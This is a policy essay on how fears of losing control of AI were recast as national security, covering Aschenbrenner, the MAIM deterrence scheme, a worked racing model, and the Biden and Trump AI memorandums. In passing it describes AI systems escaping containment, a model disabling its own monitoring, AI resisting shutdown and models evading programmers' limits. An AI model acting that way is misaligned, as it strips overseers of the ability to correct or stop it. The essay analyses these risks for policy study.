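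In late 2022 the State Department asked Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, to study the risks. VentureBeat dates the start of the work to October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spoke with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and elsewhere, then proposed an action plan in *Defense in Depth*. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that nobody had commissioned. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) followed in November.

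RAND, a research organization that has long advised the Pentagon, published a paper on AGI in February 2025. Its co-author Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, presented the argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), he asked senators to plan for AGI but did not claim to know when it would arrive. The same month, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt once ran Google and chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

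| Text | Place of loss of control | Enemy | Request to government | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | One of two main dangers | No named country | A licensing agency, legal liability, a treaty | Press coverage, but no such agency |
| *Situational Awareness* | A solvable problem that needs time | China and other authoritarian powers | A government AGI project and tighter security | Wide circulation and a dispute about its effects |
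| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Absent from the recommendation | China | A program to reach AGI first | Criticism from other strategists |
| Mitre | The extreme case of one problem in five | No single enemy | Planning for all five problems | Headlines about weapons, then exercises and further papers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of three main threats | Rival states, terrorists and AI itself | Deterrence, control of chips, domestic industry | Debate about detection and escalation |

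### How loss of control became a reason to hurry

Harris and colleagues named two catastrophic dangers, weaponization and loss of control. They defined loss of control as a future system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. They worried that thieves would turn stolen American models against the United States, but their executive summary does not mention China. They traced much of the danger to competition among companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which pushed them to spend on capability at the expense of safety.

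They mostly wanted regulation. The executive branch would impose temporary safeguards and control exports of AI chips and other supplies. Congress would then create an agency to license AI development. It would also make developers liable under civil and criminal law. Finally, a treaty and an international agency would extend the rules abroad. They borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear nonproliferation. For AI, it means how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the current best. As an example, they described rules that would keep anyone from training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in less than 18 months.

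The cover of Gladstone's plan carried a notice, routine for contractors, that it did not reflect the State Department's views, and the government did not create the licensing agency it proposed. A year later the firm published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which treats China as a genuine competitor and warns that a national project built from existing components could put "CCP trojan horses" in its own data centers. Gladstone had moved from asking the government to regulate AI companies to asking how a government project could keep China out. Critics of the security framing predict this change of emphasis, though Gladstone is only one firm and had worried about theft from the start.

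Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously. He called controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem, and wrote that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thought the problem was solvable. If solving it mainly takes time, safety depends on a country being far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down at the critical moment. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, including perhaps six extra months of research, but that a lead of one or two months would not.

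An official could understand everything Aschenbrenner said about loss of control and still conclude that America should develop AI faster, because he connected that danger to the threat from China. He wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, and the scenario that worried him most was China stealing the model that automates AI research. He expected the government to have some form of AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

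The commission on China recommended such a project five months later, asking Congress for a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for the things they need. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, before other orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which listed the program first among its 32 recommendations. The recommendation defines AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but doesn't mention how anyone would control such a system.

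The commission's request went furthest towards endorsing a race and gave loss of control the least attention. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in the administration or Congress in regulating AI. That helps explain why the commissioners' message was easier to deliver than Gladstone's, though it doesn't show that either message changed anyone's mind.

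RAND's approach was to refuse to rank the dangers. Mitre gave the senators five problems:

- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to hit back.
- **Systemic shifts:** countries that adopt AGI well might gain power over those that adopt it badly, whoever invents it.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
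- **Artificial entities:** AGI might act as an independent power in the world. In the extreme case, its goals would give it a reason to resist being turned off.
- **Instability:** the pursuit of AGI might provoke a conflict, even if the belief that it gives a decisive advantage is wrong.

In an interview that RAND published, Mitre explained why he didn't want leaders to concentrate on any one of these. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the only aim is to keep the American lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium until people are certain they can control the technology would deal with a rogue AI, but China or another country might use the pause to get ahead. His own, more modest advice was that the government should find out what the best models can do and let its cyber operators experiment with them.

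This is probably the fairest of the five texts, but readers could still focus on whichever problem they preferred. The Washington Times (2025) covered the testimony in its Threat Status newsletter and led with the "wonder weapons". RAND later ran a series of exercises, "Day After AGI", in which participants play a committee of the National Security Council that must recommend a response. In September, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on the fifth problem. Security experts were clearly willing to spend time on AGI, though they already knew how to study rivalry between states.

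### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted officials to treat AI as a national security issue, but they opposed the commission's proposed Manhattan Project. They argued that satellites would easily spot a desert compound housing such a project, that a large fraction of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively to take orders from whoever won the race. They also dismissed voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

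Hendrycks and colleagues' main worry about control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If one system could do first-rate research at 100 times human speed, its owner could run 10,000 copies around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people would struggle to follow what was happening. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages, and safeguards for the systems at the start are unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if people begin a recursion at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

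"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) also describes two slower or cruder ways to lose control. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer function without AI, or a single person might release a capable system with no safeguards. But an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, tempts governments most, because the process that might escape control could also give its owner a lasting monopoly on power.

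The scheme they proposed is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without expecting its own ruin. It works as follows:

1. A state considers a project that could give it a monopoly on superintelligence, probably through a recursion.
2. Its rivals learn about the project through spying or inspections.
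3. They consider how it might end. If the state loses control, the escaped AI threatens everyone. If the state keeps control, it can dictate terms to everyone else. The rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project.
4. They sabotage it. They might begin by bribing or blackmailing insiders, or by quietly spoiling the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply through computer networks, and as a last resort they could bomb the data center or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
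5. The state foresees all this and does not begin.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this describes the existing situation, since data centers are hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground data center might take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it. In their view, governments still need to recognize their position and keep it stable.

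The third step makes one state's loss of control every state's concern. Beijing and Washington would each have reason to care whether the other country's laboratories can shut down their own models. The argument can also persuade officials who doubt that an AI could escape, because they can fear a rival's success instead. In 1945, Franck's committee similarly offered idealists and hawks separate reasons to delay the arms race.

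Deterrence through sabotage has a similar weakness. A government that sabotages a rival's project mainly because it fears the rival will win may have no objection to an equally dangerous project of its own. It would hold back only while it believed that others could find and stop the project. And a government that was simply losing the race could always say that it was protecting humanity from an accident.

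### Detecting a project and containing a fight

Deterrence fails if rivals notice a project too late. During the Cold War, each side could count many of the other's missile silos from above. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. A more efficient method might also let a smaller site do the work of a large one. And if AI designing better AI compressed a decade of progress into a year, rivals might have only weeks to detect it, agree on what they had seen, and act.

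Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways for states to monitor rivals' AI projects. They think ordinary espionage would reveal a lot, because a flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that states with nothing to hide would have a reason to accept them. Eventually, AI systems might inspect a rival's site and report only whether it was obeying the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. They call this idea speculative.

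The proposals are reasonable but partly conflict. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for AI companies to protect their models much better against terrorists and other rogue actors, but this would also obstruct the foreign spies on whom deterrence depends. Inspection would remove the conflict, but it requires the kind of access that Stalin refused when the Baruch Plan proposed it. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a credible threat of sabotage would make refusal riskier now than it was in 1946, which is possible but untested.

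The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. A government whose data center has been attacked may retaliate without considering whether the attack was proportionate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree in advance on an escalation ladder, from spying at the bottom to broader hostilities at the top, so that each side knows how to interpret an attack. They also propose building large data centers far from cities and developing more ways to disable AI projects through computer networks. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

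Remote data centers would save lives in an attack, but they might also make a leader more willing to order one. Hendrycks and colleagues like secret cyberattacks partly because training runs go wrong unpredictably anyway, which provides cover. But a victim that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault may not be deterred, and it may blame a rival for its own engineers' mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, even if a particular attack is not. This helps more with deterrence than with mistaken blame.

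The comparison with mutual assured destruction makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) sound more stable than it is. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack and can leave its missiles alone until then. A state that relies on MAIM has to act before the danger arrives, based on an estimate, which is closer to a preventive strike on a weapons program. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet did not end Iran's program, but their plan does not require sabotage to stop a program permanently, because they see the standoff as a way to gain time for verification rather than something to maintain for decades.

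*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, offers evidence for both sides of the wider dispute about security language. It shows that a strategist concerned with the survival of states can argue for restraint on superintelligence without asking anyone to put humanity first. But it also recommends AI-enabled weapons, domestic chip factories and a larger arsenal for sabotage, all of which a defense ministry could adopt while ignoring the restraint.

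### Whether Aschenbrenner described a race or helped to start one

The sharpest criticism of Aschenbrenner came from people who shared his fear of superintelligence. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) objected that he presents his essay as a description of the future, but the essay makes that future more likely. Deogin relied on Sears's thesis that warnings about humanity fail when governments interpret them as warnings about national survival. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one unambiguously refers to the danger from AI.

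Word counts are weak evidence, as they were for Biden's executive order. The stronger criticism concerns money. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that AGI would be so expensive that a government might have to help pay for it. If so, the government can choose whether to pay, and Aschenbrenner was trying to influence that choice while describing the outcome as close to inevitable. Deogin thought "The Project" would probably never happen without the national security argument. Aschenbrenner also dismissed the alternative of a pause in a few words.

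Deogin doubted that America would ever use its lead for safety, because officials who believe that survival depends on being ahead will always find a reason to extend their lead. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb program had failed.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply, with good evidence, that the race already existed. The National Security Commission on AI wrote at length about China in 2019, and the United States began broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In February 2024, Harris and colleagues described an "acute competitive dynamic" among the leading AI companies. If a race is under way, someone who says so is reporting a fact, and critics should dispute that fact rather than complain about the effects of mentioning it.

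It also matters whether he was right about how long it would take to make a superintelligent system safe. If researchers could do it with another six months of work, the safest country to have in the lead is one that can spare six months. If it would take decades, a lead of a year or two is nearly useless, and trying to gain it only brings the danger closer. Many people who argue about his tone really disagree about how long the work would take.

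Both sides conflate several kinds of competition. In 2024, companies were racing to build AGI, and the American and Chinese governments were competing over chips and military technology, but neither fact shows that the two governments were racing each other to superintelligence. Ivanka Trump shared the essay in September 2024, and the commission on China made its recommendation in November, but the commission already had its own reasons to want such a program. The essay probably gave a specific goal and a date to officials and investors who already saw China as the rival, but there is little evidence that it did more.

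Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had made the general case against the language of racing in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned about the dangers of a real race, but also argued that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, because it encourages people to neglect safety, makes foreign researchers look like enemies and discourages cooperation that would make everyone safer. Such talk can also start a real race. They suggested describing AI as a technology that countries could develop for shared benefit. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

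*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies invoke the race with China to oppose safety rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI after its supporters warned that America could otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri accepts that AI is a national security problem but argues that deregulation makes it worse, because a country that drops its safeguards gains a lead it cannot keep. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

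That figure is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose case for safety depends on a lead of a year or more. He would answer that the gap is a reason to stop theft and tighten the supply of chips. But a lead that disappears that quickly leaves little time for safety work.

### Why states race when they know it is dangerous

Leaders can race even if they understand loss of control and care about it. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a simple model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and decides how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that ruins everyone.

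In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team would most like to win safely. Enmity is how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to win safely. A team with no enmity loses nothing if a careful rival finishes first, so it has no reason to take risks. If enmity is very high, the team sees a rival's victory as about as bad as a disaster and will accept a considerable chance of disaster to prevent it. They found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

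"Racing to the Precipice" also reports a surprising result: the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up to catch up. This is a warning for any plan that relies on states watching each other. It doesn't refute Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, because the teams in the model cannot sabotage anyone.

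The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose a slow AI program or a fast one. A slow program adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an accident that harms both states, and a fast one adds 10. An accident does an amount of harm *A* to each state, and losing the race does an amount *D* to the loser. The faster state wins, and if both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of losing.

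With *A* set to 100 and *D* to 40, the table shows the expected harm to one state, first from the accident and then from losing the race.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| State goes slow | 4 + 20 = 24 | 12 + 40 = 52 |
| State goes fast | 12 + 0 = 12 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

The state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both go fast and each expects to lose 40, compared with 24 if both had gone slowly. Each has an even chance of losing the race in either case, but the risk of an accident is 20 percent when both go fast and 4 percent when both go slowly.

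Other values of *A* and *D* give the same result as long as *D* is large enough. Switching from slow to fast always adds 8 percentage points of accident risk, which raises expected harm by 0.08*A*. It also lowers the chance of losing by 50 percentage points, from 50% to zero against a slow rival and from 100% to 50% against a fast one, which reduces expected harm by 0.5*D*. Going fast is therefore better whenever 0.5*D* is greater than 0.08*A*, or *D* is greater than 0.16*A*. In this example, a government will race even if it thinks an accident would be six times as bad as losing.

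If officials begin with *A* at 100 and *D* at 10, the ratio *D*/*A* is 0.10 and they prefer to go slowly. An advocate's briefing on superintelligence then convinces them that an accident would be twice as bad as they had thought, which raises *A* to 200, and that losing to China would be four times as bad, which raises *D* to 40. The ratio is now 0.20, so they want to race, even though they fear an accident more than before. If *D* had risen only to 15, the ratio would have fallen to 0.075. A security argument that raises both fears helps only if it lowers *D*/*A*.

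Real governments make many decisions over many years, can watch and respond to each other, and depend on companies with aims of their own, so cooperation may be easier than the example suggests. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to reason roughly as in the example. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think a race could lead governments to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

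The example also shows which quantities the five texts raise. The commission's recommendation raises *D* but not *A*. Harris and colleagues mostly raise *A*. Aschenbrenner raises both, and because he thinks a lead makes an accident less likely, he would reject the assumption that the faster program is more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues also raise both, but their scheme aims to remove the reward for speed as well. If sabotage wiped out any lead a fast program gained, going fast would no longer save 0.5*D*, and a state would have no reason to take the extra risk.

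An advocate could also focus on the risk of haste rather than on *A* or *D*. If officials believed that a fast program added 40 points of accident risk instead of 10, they would go slowly unless *D* exceeded 0.76*A*. To persuade them, the advocate would need evidence of how rushed programs go wrong, and none of the five texts offered much.

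## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and the 2026 memorandum that replaced it

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Mitre and the other strategists, who could only advise, a president can order agencies to act. On defense and intelligence, he often does so through a national security memorandum, a written instruction that needs no vote in Congress. Joe Biden signed one about AI, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, and Donald Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Both memorandums treated AI as a top security matter, but neither used the phrase "loss of control".

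### The tests Biden ordered

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024) set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI in its security agencies with safeguards, and to work with other countries on rules for the technology. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies in support of these aims.

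The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, became the government's main contact with companies about testing frontier models. Before and after a model's release, it would run unclassified tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", though companies could decline to take part.

Biden assigned the classified tests to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, would test how far models could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, would test what models knew about nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of its tests would use restricted data, so their results could fall under the secrecy rules Congress first wrote in 1946. Every agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute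 within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | The NSA develops rapid classified tests for cyber threats, and Energy tries to do the same for nuclear ones |
| April 22, 2025 | The institute seeks to test at least two frontier models before release and issues guidance to developers. Energy finishes its first evaluation of a model |
| May 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute agree on a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons |
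| July 21, 2025 | The institute and Energy report to the president, and do so every year afterward |

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, before any of these dates. Before the election, *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington research organization the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that a new president would be in charge when many of the deadlines arrived, whoever won.

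### Loss of control in NSM-25

Biden came closest to addressing loss of control in his instructions for the institute's first tests. The tests had to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The second ability would be an early form of what Hendrycks and colleagues later called an intelligence recursion.

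The word "malicious" makes the first test ambiguous. It fits a program that attacks hospitals without further instructions after a criminal releases it, but it poorly describes a model that a company trained for office work and that disables its own monitoring because the monitoring interferes with a task. A tester could include the second case, but the memorandum did not clearly require it.

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden also acknowledged that AI could do harm without anyone's malicious intent, and he defined AI safety to include accidents and the "unintended behavior" of models. He required several agencies to prioritize safety research, including work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. But the nine risks he told agencies to manage in their own use of AI, such as privacy harms, bias and poor performance, did not include a system that resists correction.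 The institute's guidance to developers had to cover five topics, and autonomy was not one of them.

If a test had found something alarming, the institute would have told the developer and recommended a remedy, and the president would have read about it in the annual report. NSM-25 gave nobody the power to delay a release. Even the duty to warn the developer applied to capabilities that "could be used to harm" the public, wording that implies a person is using them.

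Biden's memorandum gave much more space to competition and adoption than to testing and the risks from models. The passages on testing and risks fill about five of the 21 pages in the official printing, and most of those concern weapons and cyberattacks. Biden also ordered agencies to attract foreign researchers, speed up permits for data centers, protect AI companies from spies and buy AI faster. He warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He never named China, but CSIS judged that most of the document was about outcompeting it.

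Published accounts of the drafting support this reading. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that safety would help agencies adopt AI faster, because officials are slow to try tools they doubt. He also worried that America could have the best AI and still lose by not using it. Other officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired them, including NSC-68, which recommended a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms in 1950. Biden wanted no such buildup, as CSIS noted, but NSC-68 was an odd model for a policy of restraint. An unnamed senior official took more interest in safety and called NSM-25 a "formal charter" for the institute. CSIS doesn't identify anyone who pressed for the autonomy tests or resisted them.

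Critics of the security framing could reasonably complain that even a sympathetic administration defended safety to this audience as a way to go faster. Defenders of the framing could answer that Sullivan was speaking to people whose job is to adopt new technology, and that a presidential order did include tests for autonomy.

### Banned uses, waivers and a secret annex

On the same day, the administration published the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security". It set rules for the security agencies' own use of AI, both frontier models and older kinds. It banned some uses and classed others as "high impact", for instance when an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety or civil rights. Agencies had to test high-impact systems, train their users, monitor the results and list the systems in a yearly inventory.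 The framework left autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09.

One of the bans was on removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is arguably a better safeguard against loss of control than anything in the testing program. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that armies would gradually hand their decisions to AI, and the American government had forbidden itself to hand over this one. The ban shows that security officials can also see danger in their own government's use of AI.

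CSIS explains that an agency's chief AI officer could waive the precautions for high-impact uses if, for example, following them would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power, had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and had to review every waiver annually.

NSM-25 also had a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues". The only example in the public text is countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex may have covered models that evade their operators, but people without clearances cannot find out.

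### What Trump kept, dropped and added

Trump's stated purpose in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dependence on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* added that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Trump wanted security staff to have frontier models from several companies "without delay".

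Unlike Biden, he also required security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and NSPM-11 defines each word. A steerable system is one whose internal behavior people can shape so that it pursues the objectives they give it. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct as needed. This is close to a ban on adopting AI that could escape its operators. Agencies also had to make research on these qualities a priority, if Congress provided the money.

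The requirement covers only AI that the agencies adopt, so NSPM-11 would do little about a model that evades its developers inside a company before any agency has bought it. Under NSM-25, government testers would at least have examined such a model before its public release, if the company agreed. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of models before release.

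NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition covers a loss of performance or data, whether from a malfunction or an attack. It does not clearly cover a model that performs well while pursuing the wrong goal. Trump's staff may have needed the term for the classified annex, which was due within 90 days, or they may have forgotten to remove it when editing.

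#### Who can switch a system off

Trump told agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. The instruction followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

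NSPM-11 would require a developer to get permission before disabling or repairing a model the government uses. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise turn off software in the middle of an operation, as could an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems. But the developer often understands the model best and may be the first to learn that it is misbehaving, and the public text has no emergency procedure. Whether the requirement makes these systems safer or more dangerous depends on how closely the government monitors them and how quickly it answers developers' requests.

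#### Theft, weapons and the NSA

Trump largely continued Biden's efforts to prevent the theft of AI models. He told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to help willing companies protect their best models, including from distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the original model's answers. The government might vet employees, share intelligence about threats or help to secure data centers. These measures should make it harder for China to catch up, but they do little about a model that its own developer cannot stop.

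He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) suggested that the revision might loosen the rules for non-lethal systems while keeping a person in charge of lethal ones. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said that it could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Both were written within a week of the memorandum. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early October there was no public sign of the new directive or the annex.

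Unlike Biden, Trump did not include the secretary of commerce among the addressees of his memorandum, and he gave no role to the civilian institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. He told the NSA and the director of national intelligence to draw up standard methods for testing AI and publish them "where appropriate". A week later he widened the NSA's authority over the security of sensitive government networks, as HSToday reported in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

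| | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | The civilian AI Safety Institute, with the NSA and the Department of Energy for classified tests | The NSA and the director of national intelligence write the methods for security agencies |
| Loss of control | Voluntary tests of frontier models for autonomy and "malicious behavior" | Systems that agencies adopt must be steerable and controllable |
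| Limits on use | A framework of banned and high-impact uses, with waivers | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and a new weapons directive to come |
| Secrecy | Public text and framework, classified annex | Public text, classified annex to follow, test methods possibly secret |
| Fate | Rescinded after 19 months | In force, with at least two deadlines apparently missed |

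### What the security form bought

In NSM-25, Biden gave dozens of orders to the whole security apparatus without a vote in Congress. He also gave a young civilian institute a recognized place among much older and better-funded agencies, which would have been hard to get through legislation. These are gains in attention and authority.

The 2024 memorandum's effects were smaller than advocates of the security framing might have hoped. Biden could not use it to appropriate money, and it put no obligations on AI companies, although the power to compel companies is one of the main things the security argument is supposed to deliver. His 2023 executive order, which used the milder language of risk, had gone further. Shaw notes that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report to the government.

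A president can generally revoke a predecessor's memorandum. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but he did not revoke NSM-25 until more than 16 months later. The security label may have protected it. Shaw had observed in January 2025 that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations, and that safety provisions that placed no requirements on companies had some chance of surviving. But he also pointed out that a president can quietly tell agencies to stop carrying out a memorandum long before rescinding it, so NSM-25 may have had little effect during those 16 months.

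Shaw expected the parts of the 2024 memorandum aimed at foreign rivals to last and the parts on bias to go first, and he was about right. The 2026 memorandum kept the protection from theft and the pushes for computing power and talent, but dropped the civilian tests, the framework and the aim of building international rules. Deudney would have predicted this from the habits of security institutions. The demand for controllable systems is an exception, since it concerns the machine and not a rival. Its usefulness depends on the NSA's tests. Without a demanding test, an agency could describe almost any system that keeps logs and has an off switch as controllable.

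Individual agencies still have their own limits, but these can weaken too. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in September 2026 and kept several bans, including one on making arrests on the basis of AI output alone. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, even a ban, if the exception is consistent with the law and governmentwide policy. Biden's framework had allowed waivers of precautions for high-impact uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Neither outlet attributes the change to NSPM-11.

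### Whether NSPM-11 loosened or tightened control

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had scrapped the framework of banned and high-impact uses and offered only "lip service" to rights in its place. It also criticized language that protects the privacy of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. EPIC's account of the public text is mostly fair, but Trump also ordered a new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, which could restore some of the limits. EPIC was concerned with surveillance and discrimination, but the framework had also contained the nuclear ban. NSPM-11 doesn't repeat that ban, although other policies may preserve it.

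Writing for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw NSPM-11 and the executive order of June 2 as more cautious than Trump's policies of 2025, when the White House had promised to dismantle regulation and win a race with China. He attributed the change partly to evidence of AI models getting around the limits that programmers had set for them, and partly to the dispute with Anthropic and the hacking ability of its Mythos model. If he is right about the first cause, loss of control did influence a president who had little sympathy for AI regulation, though more through events than through how anyone described the threat.

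Klare's evidence from the memorandum itself is weaker. He quotes Trump as requiring rigorous testing "to protect American warfighters", but the quotation joins two sentences. Trump gives protecting warfighters as the reason for stopping companies from disabling their products, then adds the testing requirement. Biden had also required testing, so the requirement was new only compared with Trump's own earlier policy.

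The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, published opinions by Nguyen and Horowitz together in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The more favorable one is by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. He thinks the government is learning to live with technology that it neither builds nor owns. On his reading, it will test AI in-house, put its standards into contracts and cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong. This is the most encouraging interpretation for anyone worried about loss of control, but the agencies had yet to produce the tests it describes.

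Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. He wrote that experts in both parties had long wanted commanders to be accountable for how they use AI, and that a revision of Directive 3000.09 was already coming. He doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability, and asked what the country gains by depriving itself of one of its leading AI companies.

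Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to take a larger role. Nguyen would use that year's defense and intelligence bills to put the rules for autonomous weapons and the requirements for testing and accountability into law, and to fund independent evaluation. A later president could not revoke a law by signing a memorandum, but its supporters would first have to win votes in Congress, which Biden and Trump did not need for their memoranda.

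## How the British and American AI safety institutes became security bodies

The civilian institute that Biden put in charge of testing frontier models, and that Trump left out of NSPM-11, had a larger British counterpart. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name. In February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new American name did not include "security", but many of the tasks Lutnick gave the office concerned national security.

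Research on catastrophic risks grew in Britain, but in the United States loss of control was missing from the new list of tasks. An advocate of the security framing could say that both men saved this research by giving it a label their colleagues could support, but then it should have done well in both countries.

### What Kyle kept and dropped

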